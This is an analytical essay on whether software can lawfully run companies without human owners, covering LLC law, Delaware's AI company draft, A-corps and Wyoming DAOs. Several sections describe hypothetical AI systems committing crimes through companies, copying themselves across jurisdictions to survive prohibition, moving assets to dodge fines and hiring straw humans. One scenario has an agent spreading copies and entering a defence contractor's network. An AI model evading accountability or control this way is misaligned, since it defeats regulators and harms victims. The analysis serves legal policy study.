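No American court appears to have ruled on whether an LLC can continue permanently without members, whether or not software controls it. Some states have passed laws against AI personhood, but these do not address whether a non-person can run a company, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out.

The nearest evidence comes from cases about other artificial bodies, such as companies and units of government. In 53 decisions on whether such a body was a legal person, judges most often considered whether a statute made it one (47 per cent of cases) and whether it could sue and be sued (40 per cent). The second test is circular, because the ability to sue usually results from being a legal person. Judges considered autonomy in only 2 per cent of cases, and hardly ever considered awareness or intelligence.

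These decisions suggest that a court is unlikely to declare an AI system a person without legislation. They are much less of an obstacle to Bayern, because he asks the court to recognise an LLC, which a statute already makes a legal person with the power to sue. However, in a quarter of the decisions from lower state courts, judges considered whether the body was made up of individuals. This is less favourable to Bayern, because Elm House would not be made up of individuals whether it had no members or was cross-owned.

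## The case for prohibiting companies without human control

Scherer expects courts to stop memberless companies, but LoPucki wants governments to prevent any company that software alone controls. Bayern saw few systematic downsides to letting software use companies and recommended experimenting before legislatures wrote any rules. LoPucki replies that humans should not allow the experiment.

### Why crime might suit an algorithmic entity

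A program would have an advantage over humans in crime because it can't be arrested, imprisoned or killed. In a legitimate business, such as renting out houses, it may or may not outperform them. LoPucki therefore expects algorithmic entities to prosper "first and most" in criminal, terrorist and other anti-social activities. In one of his examples, which comes from speculation among Bitcoin enthusiasts, an anonymous LLC would match hired killers with customers and launder its fees through layers of other companies.

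The founder gains some protection too. If a founder tells a program only to maximise financial return, puts it in charge of a company and gives up control, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended a crime the program later arranges. Legal scholars call this problem the accountability gap. LoPucki thinks prosecutors might still bring a lesser charge of launching the program recklessly. California has since narrowed the gap for civil claims. A state law in force since January 2026 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

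LoPucki also expects algorithmic entities to react faster than human-run businesses and to keep the knowledge that other firms lose when staff leave. These advantages would help lawful businesses as much as criminal ones. Only the freedom from punishment favours crime in particular, so much of the case for prohibition depends on how much the fear of punishment now deters companies from crime.

### What the company adds to the program

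Software can do a lot of damage without a company. LoPucki imagines a program that encrypts people's files and demands payment in Bitcoin to unlock them. The program needs no legal identity to commit the crime or collect the money, but without one it would struggle to spend the money in the ordinary economy, because it could not lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheated it.

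The program could pose as a human, but that would be fraud, and someone might discover it at any time. Business partners would also expect to meet the same person more than once. In LoPucki's account, a company solves both problems. The program can have one formed quickly and lawfully, and businesspeople are used to dealing with companies. They are also used to meeting different employees, so a series of hired humans could represent the company without anyone suspecting that no human controls it.

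LoPucki thinks this fills a gap in warnings about AI takeover, which seldom explained how a program would gain power over people. A program that controlled a company could earn money lawfully, invest it and pay humans to act on its behalf. Unlike his argument about crime, LoPucki's argument that such a program could threaten humanity assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in 2018. He supports it mainly with surveys of experts and warnings from well-known technologists.

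LoPucki blames several features of company law. One is that software can control many kinds of entities besides LLCs. Delaware corporations normally have a board of human directors, but the statute lets the founding certificate provide otherwise. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate gave it no board and made an LLC its manager. Delaware issued the charter and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. This is evidence that the registry checks little, though a judge might still read the statute differently.

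A company can also avoid an unfavorable law by merging with a foreign company or converting into one, often without moving its business. Governments usually do not know who controls the companies they charter, and LoPucki argues that competition to sell charters discourages them from asking.

### The willing collaborator

Bayern had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that software with "a single willing collaborator" who is a legal person can already do almost anything a company can, so removing the last human owner would add little risk.

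LoPucki disagrees, first because almost any human would refuse to do some things, while an algorithmic entity would have no sympathy for its victims unless someone programmed it to. That exception matters more than it did in 2018, since developers now train commercial models to refuse many harmful requests. But a founder who wanted a ruthless program would look for one without such training.

LoPucki also argues that the government can deter a human owner by threatening prison, and that friends and relatives can do so by making the owner ashamed. He concedes, however, that an algorithmic entity might be deterred from a particular way of pursuing its goal, though not from the goal itself. This concession is significant because a big enough fine makes crime a bad way to pursue a goal of making money, but a fine would deter a program built to cause terror only if the program ran short of funds.

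Finally, LoPucki points out that software can copy itself. An online business can form another company, which he says costs as little as $70 in some places, and install the same program there. If one government revokes a company's charter, its copies elsewhere keep operating. A human who wanted the same resilience would have to recruit trustworthy people to run the copies or run them all personally, and running them all would give a court grounds to treat them as one business. A company could also create a second company that carries out a single illegal task and then ceases to exist, which *Human Indignity* (2018) calls a "suicidal corporation".

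An entity could also guard against prohibition by copying itself into several jurisdictions. LoPucki supposes that ten jurisdictions each have a 90 per cent chance of adopting a ban. If an entity had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. The chance that at least one jurisdiction would hold out is about 65 per cent if the ten decisions were independent, and lower if governments imitated or pressured one another.

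### Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations

Some of the 2026 arguments for prohibition repeat LoPucki's, but legislators are now considering bills on AI-run companies. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against granting AI systems any form of legal personhood. They count companies run entirely by machines as an indirect way of granting it. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

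Supporters of prohibition start from the fact that a machine corporation has nobody to imprison, so the worst it can face is a fine or dissolution. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the more general point that a legal system gets people to perform their duties partly by threatening their bodies and feelings, and AI systems have neither in the relevant sense. The usual solution is to trace whatever an AI system does to a legal person, and through that person to identifiable humans. For Elm House after Dana's departure, the tracing would end at the company.

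Hoel and Aguirre also argue that crimes by these companies would be hard to prove. Many crimes require intent, and prosecutors usually establish a company's intent from what its employees knew and meant. Markovic explains that in a machine corporation, the equivalent evidence would be in the program's reasoning logs, which might run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in formats that people find harder to read. Investigators could use software to search the logs, so the volume may be a much smaller problem than logs that nobody can interpret or that the company has deleted.

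In the main scenario, thousands of machine corporations are registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allows decentralised autonomous organisations, whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. The companies do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one computer user overwhelms a network by posing as many, except that here each false identity would have a legal right to sue.

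There is no known case of this scenario. Court challenges would be expensive, and a company that keeps moving its assets may find it hard to keep a bank account. But the scenario is relevant to how governments could control AI-run companies. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that these companies pose no special problem because governments can dissolve them. The scenario answers that argument, because dissolving one company achieves little if a copy has already taken over its business.

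Hoel and Aguirre also fear a slippery slope, in which AI systems use a company's rights to press for the rights that human beings have. The history they recount suggests that this may be less likely than they fear. They trace the idea of an artificial person to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 gave monasteries certain rights but treated these as different in kind from a human being's. Law has kept a similar distinction since. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, replies that people anthropomorphise AI systems far more readily than companies, and that AI systems can argue for their own rights. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about politics, and the case against companies that cannot be punished does not depend on it.

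### A worked example of deterrence

Markovic reports Hoel and Aguirre's argument that a machine corporation can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while the people running a competing company must also consider prison. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates the difference.

A property business has 100 houses with dangerous wiring. By hiding the fault, it can sell each house for $10,000 more, a gain of $1 million. The chance of a conviction is 20 per cent, and the fine is $30,000 per house, or $3 million in total.

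Suppose first that one woman owns and manages the business, which has $6 million in assets. Her expected fine is 20 per cent of $3 million, or $600,000, so the fraud would still pay if a fine were the only risk. But she could also go to prison, and she would give up $3 million to avoid that, so the risk of prison is equivalent to losing another $600,000 on average. With both risks counted, she expects to lose $200,000 from the fraud, so she repairs the wiring.

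If software runs the same business with no human in control, the fine is the only deterrent, and the fraud has an expected profit of $400,000. The court could deter a profit-seeker by raising the fine above the gain divided by the chance of conviction, in this case $1 million divided by 0.2, or $5 million. The company has $6 million, so it could pay such a fine.

Now suppose the software splits the business into 100 companies, each with one house to sell and $5,000 in capital. Each company transfers the money from its sale to a sister company before it can be fined. A convicted company can pay only $5,000, whatever fine the judge imposes. The expected loss is $1,000 per company, or $100,000 in total.

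| | Owner-managed firm | One software-run firm | 100 software-run companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the fraud | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected fine actually paid | $600,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of prison | $600,000 | none | none |
| Expected result | loss of $200,000 | profit of $400,000 | profit of $900,000 |

Forming the hundred companies at $70 each would cost $7,000. Even certain conviction would not deter them, because they would lose $500,000 between them and keep the other half of the gain. If a court treated them as a single business and also recovered the sale money, they would have $1.5 million at stake. That would still not be enough, because a 20 per cent chance of losing $1.5 million is an expected loss of $300,000, which is less than the gain.

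The example assumes that the software considers only money. A program trained to obey the law might repair the wiring without first calculating whether doing so makes financial sense, as many human owners would.

### Thin capital and shared defects

Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, models the problem in the table's last column. His abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when the people behind such an entity would still have a reason to take proper care. Because an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, its owners can divide their activity among many entities with little money in each. A rule that every entity must hold some minimum capital then becomes ineffective. In Zucca's model, owners keep most of the protection from liability even if they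 divide the activity less finely than they could, with a few units in each entity.

He also sees a danger in honest businesses, because many entities will run on the same model and a single defect can cause harm in all of them at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of 100 rental companies has a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly passing a faulty boiler as safe, and that each mistake costs $50,000. If the mistakes are independent, the group can expect about one a year and can insure against it cheaply. If they all come from one defect in a shared model, the companies have no losses for decades and then owe $5 million in the same week.

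A model's developer is in the best position to prevent harm by companies that the model controls, but under current rules it bears only a small part of the loss. Zucca compares this arrangement to securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors. The developer is like the bank, and the victims are like investors who never agreed to buy and could not set a price. A bank that securitises loans must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. Zucca concludes that a developer would need to bear nearly all of the losses that companies using its model cannot pay.

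Capital rules borrowed from insurance might not help much. Insurance regulation can require enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 per cent of outcomes. A shared failure with a yearly chance of one in 300 falls within that 0.5 per cent, and the required capital need not cover it. A developer that halved the chance would still have to hold the same capital, so the rule would do little to reward reducing the risk.

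Zucca does not argue for a ban. He thinks limited liability for AI entities can be compatible with proper care if the law adds up liability across companies under common control and makes developers pay for defects. The problem he describes also arises when every entity has a human owner, so it is a poor reason to prohibit only entities without one.

### What human-run companies already do

Much of what the prohibitionists fear already happens with existing companies. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax abuse, says that a company formed by AI is "not entirely different" from two companies that own each other, an arrangement people have been able to set up easily for years. Greek shipowners often incorporate in Liberia and the Marshall Islands, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks. LoPucki himself reports that shell companies made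 three-quarters of the purchases of Los Angeles homes above $5 million over a three-year period, and that one anonymous LLC built a $100 million house there in open violation of building rules.

The worked example supports this reply. If the human owner splits her business into the same 100 companies, her expected fine falls to $100,000 while her expected cost of prison stays at $600,000, so the fraud now earns her $300,000. On these figures, requiring a human in control would stop the single software-run firm but not the hundred companies, because limited liability protects the gain whether or not a human is in charge.

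However, most human-run shells have a person behind them. The Tax Justice Network expects that the man who created the circular pair in its example still manages their bank accounts and signs their contracts, so investigators can look for him through those accounts and contracts. LoPucki cites investigators who found that front men usually confess when the police arrive. The front man of an algorithmic entity could also confess, but he could only identify the program that controls it.

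A more philosophical reply is that companies were never very human. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, describes corporations as artificial agents that already live among us, and thinks making them behave deserves more attention than a robot takeover. Watson (2021) dates the separation between companies and people to the seventeenth century, when the directors of the English East India Company came to serve the shareholders' capital instead of the shareholders. Bayern similarly compares conventional companies to artificial intelligence. These arguments give good reason to doubt that human feeling guides an ordinary company's decisions, but they do less to answer the point about deterrence, because the East India Company acted through directors and clerks who could be punished.

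Markovic also mentions the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argue that giving AI systems some rights could make humans safer. At least a simple version of that argument applies to companies, because a court can take assets from a program whose company holds $6 million, while a program without a company may have nothing to take.

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. They admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human. Such people seem easy to find, since LoPucki reports that two professional directors each held more than 4,000 directorships. In the example, a hired director who understood the risk of prison and feared it as much as the owner did would want at least $600,000 to front for the single software-run firm, which would make the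 fraud unprofitable. A director who put the chance of prison at 1 per cent would do it for $30,000.

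## The case for licensing AI-run companies under a named owner

Supporters of licensing accept that software will make the decisions, but they want the state to know who owns each AI-run company and the owner to put money at risk. Hoel and Aguirre, by contrast, want a human with real control over every company.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail because AI agents can already trade, and if the United States offers them no accountable legal form, the business will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. In their view, an agent that acts through a recognised company leaves a log of its conduct, and anyone it harms can sue a defendant with assets. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the idea, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its stock trading platforms. According to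 Spotlight Delaware, he also said that no party was clearly accountable when such transactions went wrong.

That seems overstated for a firm like Morgan Stanley. Contract law already binds whoever deploys a program, and a customer of a well-known bank knows whom to sue. If the bank put the agent in a separate company, the customer could sue that company but might no longer be able to sue the richer bank, because limited liability would protect it. The argument is stronger for a program whose operator nobody can identify, but such an operator has little reason to apply for a licence, so licensing has to offer operators something they want. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the main drafter of Delaware's bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive is a liability shield.

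### Delaware's draft

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, sets out the terms. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which officials let selected firms test something under relaxed rules.

An AIC has exactly one member, who is named on its public certificate of formation. The member designates an AI agent as manager, and the agent runs the business and keeps a signed record of each action. Under the draft, an AI agent counts as a "person" when it is the manager, so it could hold an office that software cannot hold under ordinary LLC law.

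The member keeps the power to retrain the agent and to dissolve the company at any time. Section 81-702 also lets only the member sue in the company's name to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction. If a tenant stopped paying rent, the agent could not take the tenant to court by itself.

Suppose Dana wants an AIC to own her rental house. The definition of "member" includes individuals, but only an entity organised under Delaware law may apply to the sandbox, so Dana would have Oak House LLC apply and become the member of Elm House AIC. Elm House could not rent to a family, because the draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and it excludes individuals from the definition of an entity. Elm House would have to lease the house to, say, an employer that lodges staff there. On the same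 reading, a shop like Andon Market could not sell to walk-in customers. This may be a drafting error, since the draft also includes instructions for counterparties on where to take consumer complaints.

### Capital and the owner's liability

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized". Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or short-term securities. It must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business.

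Suppose the minimum is $50,000. Elm House AIC owns a house worth $300,000, has $60,000 in cash and owes $200,000 on a mortgage, so it passes. Then a faulty boiler injures one of the employer's staff, and a court awards her $400,000. The company now owes $600,000 and has assets worth $360,000. After the mortgage lender takes its $200,000, she can collect the remaining $160,000.

It is unclear whether Oak House would have to pay the rest. Section 81-303 protects the member from the company's debts if the company had enough capital at the time of the harmful act, and Elm House passed that test. But section 81-402 requires the member to add enough capital to keep the company adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. Read literally, these two sections would make Oak House contribute just over $290,000, enough to pay the injured woman in full. An AIC's owner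 would then have much less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC, and few people would want the form. The drafters probably did not intend this, because section 81-303 also rules out liability "by way of contribution or otherwise". A judge would have to reconcile that wording with the member's duty to add capital.

Even a generous ruling would not help her if Oak House had no money. An applicant must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft does not expressly require the member to remain adequately capitalised.

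The member loses its protection if it uses the company for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines broadly enough to include conduct that a person should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member is also liable if it allows business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. If the company had too little capital when the harm occurred, a victim may argue that the company was only the member's agent or instrument, but the member is not automatically liable.

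A minimum capital rule could also answer part of the case for prohibition, but its deterrent effect would depend heavily on the minimum, which the draft leaves blank. In the earlier wiring example, the fraud was profitable because each of the 100 software-run companies had only $5,000 to lose. If each had to keep $50,000 in cash, a court could collect a $50,000 fine from each. With a 20 per cent chance of conviction, expected fines would total $1 million, cancelling the gain, and the draft's annual tax of $1,000 per company would turn the fraud into a loss of $100,000. With a minimum of $5,000, the fraud would still earn $800,000 after the tax.

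### What the agent is presumed to know and intend

The draft uses presumptions so that prosecutors don't have to search a program's reasoning logs for intent. It presumes that an AI agent and its company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

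In the boiler case, the injured woman would not have to find a log entry about the danger. Her lawyer could argue that a model trained on a large part of the internet can derive that neglected boilers leak carbon monoxide, and Elm House would have to show otherwise. The draft has no test for what a model "can derive", and a general-purpose model might be able to derive most of what is in a good library. Such a broad standard would be hard on the company but would make a case against it much easier to prove.

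Neither presumption covers the member. They would help the woman win against Elm House, but she would need other evidence against Oak House or Dana.

### The sandbox and the state of the bill

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may form an AIC. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would sit on it or send delegates. An applicant could ask to be exempt from any Delaware statute, regulation or licensing requirement, but the agency that enforces the rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions.

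The applicant would have to swear that it can terminate the agent. Before dealing with anyone, the company would have to disclose that it is a temporary test and that Delaware does not endorse it, and explain where to complain. The programme would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. If the Secretary of State had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, she could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved.

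The draft is not law, and Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that it had still not reached the General Assembly. Because it imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October to request documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

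### Whether an AIC could lose its human owner

Bayern's main construction would fail for an AIC, because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member. It does not get the grace period that an ordinary Delaware LLC gets, and section 81-205 forbids the operating agreement to change this. Two AICs could not own each other either, because section 81-201 bars an AIC from being the member of an AIC.

An ordinary LLC could get around the second rule. The draft doesn't stop an AIC from owning an LLC if the AIC's stated purpose covers the investment. Elm House AIC could be the only member of Oak House LLC while Oak House LLC was the only member of Elm House AIC, so each would have an owner that wasn't human.

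Dana might instead leave Oak House LLC with no members. The draft defines a member as an individual or as a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, regardless of who owns that entity, so a memberless Oak House could qualify. But a Delaware LLC without members dissolves unless someone joins within the period its agreement allows. If Oak House dissolved, it would stop being the member of Elm House AIC, which would then dissolve too. If the agreement allowed 500 years for someone to join, Elm House's continued existence would be as uncertain as Oak House's.

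Cross-ownership one level up avoids that problem. If Oak House LLC and a third company, Ash House LLC, were each other's only member, Oak House would always have a member and could remain the member of Elm House AIC indefinitely. The draft's wording appears to permit this.

The draft requires an AIC to give its registered agent the name and contact details of a "member representative", who must be a living individual. But the member chooses the representative, who need not own anything and has no stated duty to supervise the software. By accepting the post, the representative agrees that Delaware courts may hear cases against him or her, but this consent does not itself make the representative liable. The representative resembles a straw director with fewer responsibilities, and software in control of Oak House could hire someone for the post.

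The committee would probably notice an applicant with no humans behind it, since the application asks about key personnel and their criminal convictions. But it might not notice if Dana owned Oak House at the time of the application and left a year later. An AIC must amend its certificate when its member changes, but Oak House would still be the member. The committee could adopt a rule requiring notice when a member's ownership changes.

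That safeguard would last only as long as the sandbox. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that she wants to "exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" and into ordinary state law if the tests go well. If no committee reviewed applications after that, the definition of "member" would matter much more. The draft definition does not require a human anywhere in the chain of members.

### The A-corp

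*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which is by definition run by software and owned by identifiable humans. Founders would have to disclose who owns it, and any later change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land.

The article opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models, some of which exist only for that job. Three months later, FBI agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can tell which AI decided to do this or how many AIs were involved.

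Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI to a human principal, so that a court can find the person in charge. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another by picking out a lasting unit with coherent goals. They think thick identity is necessary because owners cannot watch everything their agents do, and threatening an owner achieves little when the owner could not have prevented the harm. The law would then have to deter the AI directly, which would work only if the penalty fell on the right AI.

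Thin identity comes from ownership and digital keys. Dana would give the program that manages Elm House a master key, and that program could issue weaker credentials to other programs, such as one for purchases of up to $100. A plumber's software could check a credential against a public registry in milliseconds. Anything a program did under the company's credentials would legally count as the company's act, even if the program had exceeded its role.

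Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone designing it. Every goal takes resources, above all computing power, and the A-corp would own them. The program with the master key would therefore share full control only with programs whose goals matched its own. In the article's example, one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it may let the other compare car fares to the airport but not buy tickets. If it wrongly hands over full control, both copies rush to spend the company's money on their own plans until it runs out. The surviving companies would be those whose programs work towards consistent goals. A fine would deter them by taking resources they need for those goals, and courts would not have to decide which copies were "the same" AI.

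The credentials use technology that already secures websites and bank transfers. The claim about survival is more speculative. Competition removes companies that lose money, whether or not they break the law, so the hundred house sellers with dangerous wiring would survive it. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage splitting a business into many companies like this, and they point out that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But forming a company is cheap, so these costs would discourage splitting only if the capital requirement were substantial.

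Human ownership also makes deterrence harder. If Dana can withdraw the profits at any time, a program with goals of its own has less to lose from a fine. The article acknowledges that an owner might take everything, and suggests that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AIs spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. This would give the software something to lose, but also money to spend on purposes the owner did not choose.

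The proposal is much stricter than Delaware's on registration, which Arbel and colleagues think should eventually be compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials first, and a money launderer would not want to check them. Businesses would have to verify the agents they deal with, and might share liability if they failed to. Delaware's draft is voluntary and leaves the LLC statute as it is, so a founder who disliked the committee's conditions could put software in charge of an ordinary LLC instead and try Bayern's constructions there.

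### Brensing's holding company

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), the independent researcher Karsten Brensing proposes an arrangement that needs no new statute. A human controls a holding company, which owns an operating company and serves as its director. An AI system runs the operating company from day to day, but the holding company can veto its decisions or shut it down. Brensing favours Cyprus or Malta because both allow one company to be a director of another.

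In the terms used for Elm House, this is a human-owned, AI-run company with an extra layer. Its articles of association are unusual in that they would ban weapons work and require quarterly public reports and annual outside audits. A crime or a security breach would suspend the AI's authority, and the holding company would take over. Persistent failure to earn enough money would lead to a review.

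Brensing describes the holding company as bearing "ultimate legal liability". But the holding company is itself a limited company, so the human behind it would normally not be personally liable unless a court pierced the corporate veil. A victim would be in much the same position as the woman injured by Elm House's boiler, but without the protection of Delaware's minimum capital rule. Brensing's public reporting, though, goes well beyond what Delaware would require.

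The articles would also commit half of net profits to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. This resembles the slippery slope that Hoel and Aguirre fear, except that a founder would write it into the company's purposes. Brensing sees the structure as a basis for cooperation between humans and AI systems, whereas Arbel and colleagues are mainly concerned with deterrence. A pilot using a Cyprus company is under development, and Brensing reports no results yet.

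### Secrecy, the liability shield and who wrote the plan

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise to test AI-run companies "in daylight", but Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many records from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. The exemption covers whatever applicants and participants submit to the officials in charge. Those officials may share the records with other agencies, foreign regulators or a grand jury, but the public would not see a complaint against a participant or the findings of an investigation. Businesses often have good reason to keep their plans confidential, but complaints and findings are what the next customer would most want to see. The committee would have to publish a final report, but only after the tests were over.

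The public might not learn who owns an AIC either. Anyone who looked up Elm House AIC would find the name of Oak House LLC, and Delaware does not require an ordinary LLC to name its owners on its certificate of formation. The committee would know about Dana, but the injured woman might need a court order to identify her.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes the liability shield as a gift to systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. This objection is weaker than the one about secrecy, because Dana can already get a similar shield by letting software run an ordinary LLC, which needs no minimum capital and no committee's permission. The new risk comes more from the exemptions from other laws that the committee could grant.

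The Next Web also objects that the plan's two public authors are the official who would run the programme and Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which is helping to build it. Norm Ai sells AI compliance software, so it could profit from a new kind of company that has to document everything its agent does. Nay's interest is a reason to read the article as advocacy, but it doesn't show that Norm Ai wrote the bill. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the programme. It did report an April post in which the investor Mark Cuban said a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency usually tied to the dollar. Governor Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative.

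Delaware has a financial interest too. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to the state. Her office would also set the minimum capital, and a low figure would attract more companies.

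## Laws for blockchain organisations and Argentina's bill

Bayern relies on a private agreement to give a program's outputs legal effect, because ordinary LLC statutes give software no role. Legislators have written some newer statutes that do, for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and people usually join by acquiring digital tokens that let them vote on what it does. If a DAO has no legal form, a court may treat it as a partnership, and token holders can then be liable for its debts. The newer statutes therefore offer them limited liability.

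Vermont, Tennessee, Utah, New Hampshire, Wyoming and the Marshall Islands all have laws for blockchain organisations. The first version of Wyoming's law, in force from July 2021, let a program manage a company on its own. Legislators withdrew that permission the next year, a change directly relevant to Bayern's argument.

### Wyoming's experiment with algorithmic management

These programs are smart contracts, which carry out set steps when set conditions are met. One could hold Elm House's money and pay a plumber as soon as a tenant confirms a repair. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, a DAO is an LLC that declares itself a DAO in its founding document, the articles of organisation. In 2021 the articles could also make the DAO either "member managed" or "algorithmically managed", meaning that the smart contract managed it.

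With that choice, Dana would not have needed a clause binding Elm House to a program's output, because the statute itself gave the program the power to manage. Ordinary LLC law does not give a program that power. Under another section, the smart contract overrides most provisions of the articles if the two conflict.

Elm House would still have needed an owner at the start, because every DAO had to have at least one member. But the supplement defined a membership interest only as a share in a member-managed DAO, so it was unclear what the member of an algorithmically managed one owned. A note in the Wyoming Legislature's *21LSO-0263 Working Draft* (2020) had already suggested that the committee consider "whether an entity can have a membership interest" in such a DAO. The supplement also had no rule for the last member's departure, so the state's general LLC act governed it. Dana's exit would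 therefore have raised much the same dispute as in other states.

An algorithmically managed DAO could form only if its smart contracts were "able to be updated, modified or otherwise upgraded". This excluded the many blockchain programs that are permanent once released. But the rule required only that change be possible, and did not specify who must be able to make it. A contract that changes only when 990 of 1,000 scattered owners agree, as in Bayern's example, would still qualify, and arguably so would a contract that only the software can rewrite.

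A DAO also dissolves if it has "failed to approve any proposals or take any actions" for a year. This rule removes abandoned companies, whether or not they have members. Elm House would easily avoid dissolution, since its program sets a rent every month. If the program broke down permanently, the rule would be useful, because otherwise the company would go on owning a house with nobody to run it.

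### How Wyoming brought humans back

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) abolished the choice between the two kinds of management. Under the current wording, given in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-109* (2026), management belongs to the members or to "the members and any applicable smart contracts". Software may still do all the daily work, but it can no longer have sole power to manage. A DAO's articles must state how far its management is algorithmic, and every smart contract the DAO uses must be changeable.

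The 2022 act also dissolves a DAO when all its members have withdrawn, without the 90 days' grace that Delaware gives an LLC. Another new ground applies when a DAO is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-114* shows that this ground remains in the code. The control ground matters more because it covers cross-ownership. If Elm House and Oak House were Wyoming DAOs and each other's only member, each would have a member, but no human would control either. The dissolution section of Delaware's LLC statute has no comparable rule.

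The supplement does not define control. Dana clearly has it if she is the only member and can replace the smart contract. Bayern's company of 1,000 strangers is a harder case. No single member controls it, so a literal reader might conclude that it must dissolve. On that reading, any DAO with widely spread tokens would also have to dissolve, even though the law was meant for such organisations. A judge would probably accept control by the members as a group. Software could then keep practical control of a company whose members almost never manage to act.

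Wyoming also made it easier to ask a court to dissolve a DAO. The Wyoming Legislature's *Article 7*, part of the state's general LLC act, requires a member to apply before a court can dissolve a company that can no longer follow its own agreement. For a DAO, "any interested party" may petition, and a judge who finds that one of the listed events has happened must order dissolution. This closes a gap that protects memberless companies elsewhere, which have no member to apply. A creditor or tenant would presumably count as an interested party, but neighbours who merely dislike having an AI-controlled company as a landlord might not.

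A founder can avoid all these rules by not declaring the company to be a DAO. The supplement leaves the law for other LLCs unchanged, so Dana could form an ordinary Wyoming LLC and give it Bayern's operating agreement. It is debatable what the natural-person rule implies for that LLC. Scherer could cite the rule as evidence that legislators who considered software management insisted on a human. Bayern could reply that Wyoming's legislators knew how to require a human and did so only for DAOs. American judges often reason this way when they compare two parts of one code, so Bayern's argument is slightly stronger.

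The supplement also bars Wyoming's secretary of state from issuing a certificate of authority, the permission to do business in the state, to a DAO formed in another jurisdiction. This limits what a founder can gain by forming a DAO elsewhere, although Wyoming courts might still apply Marshall Islands law to the internal affairs of a Marshallese DAO.

### The Argentine text and the "non-human corporation"

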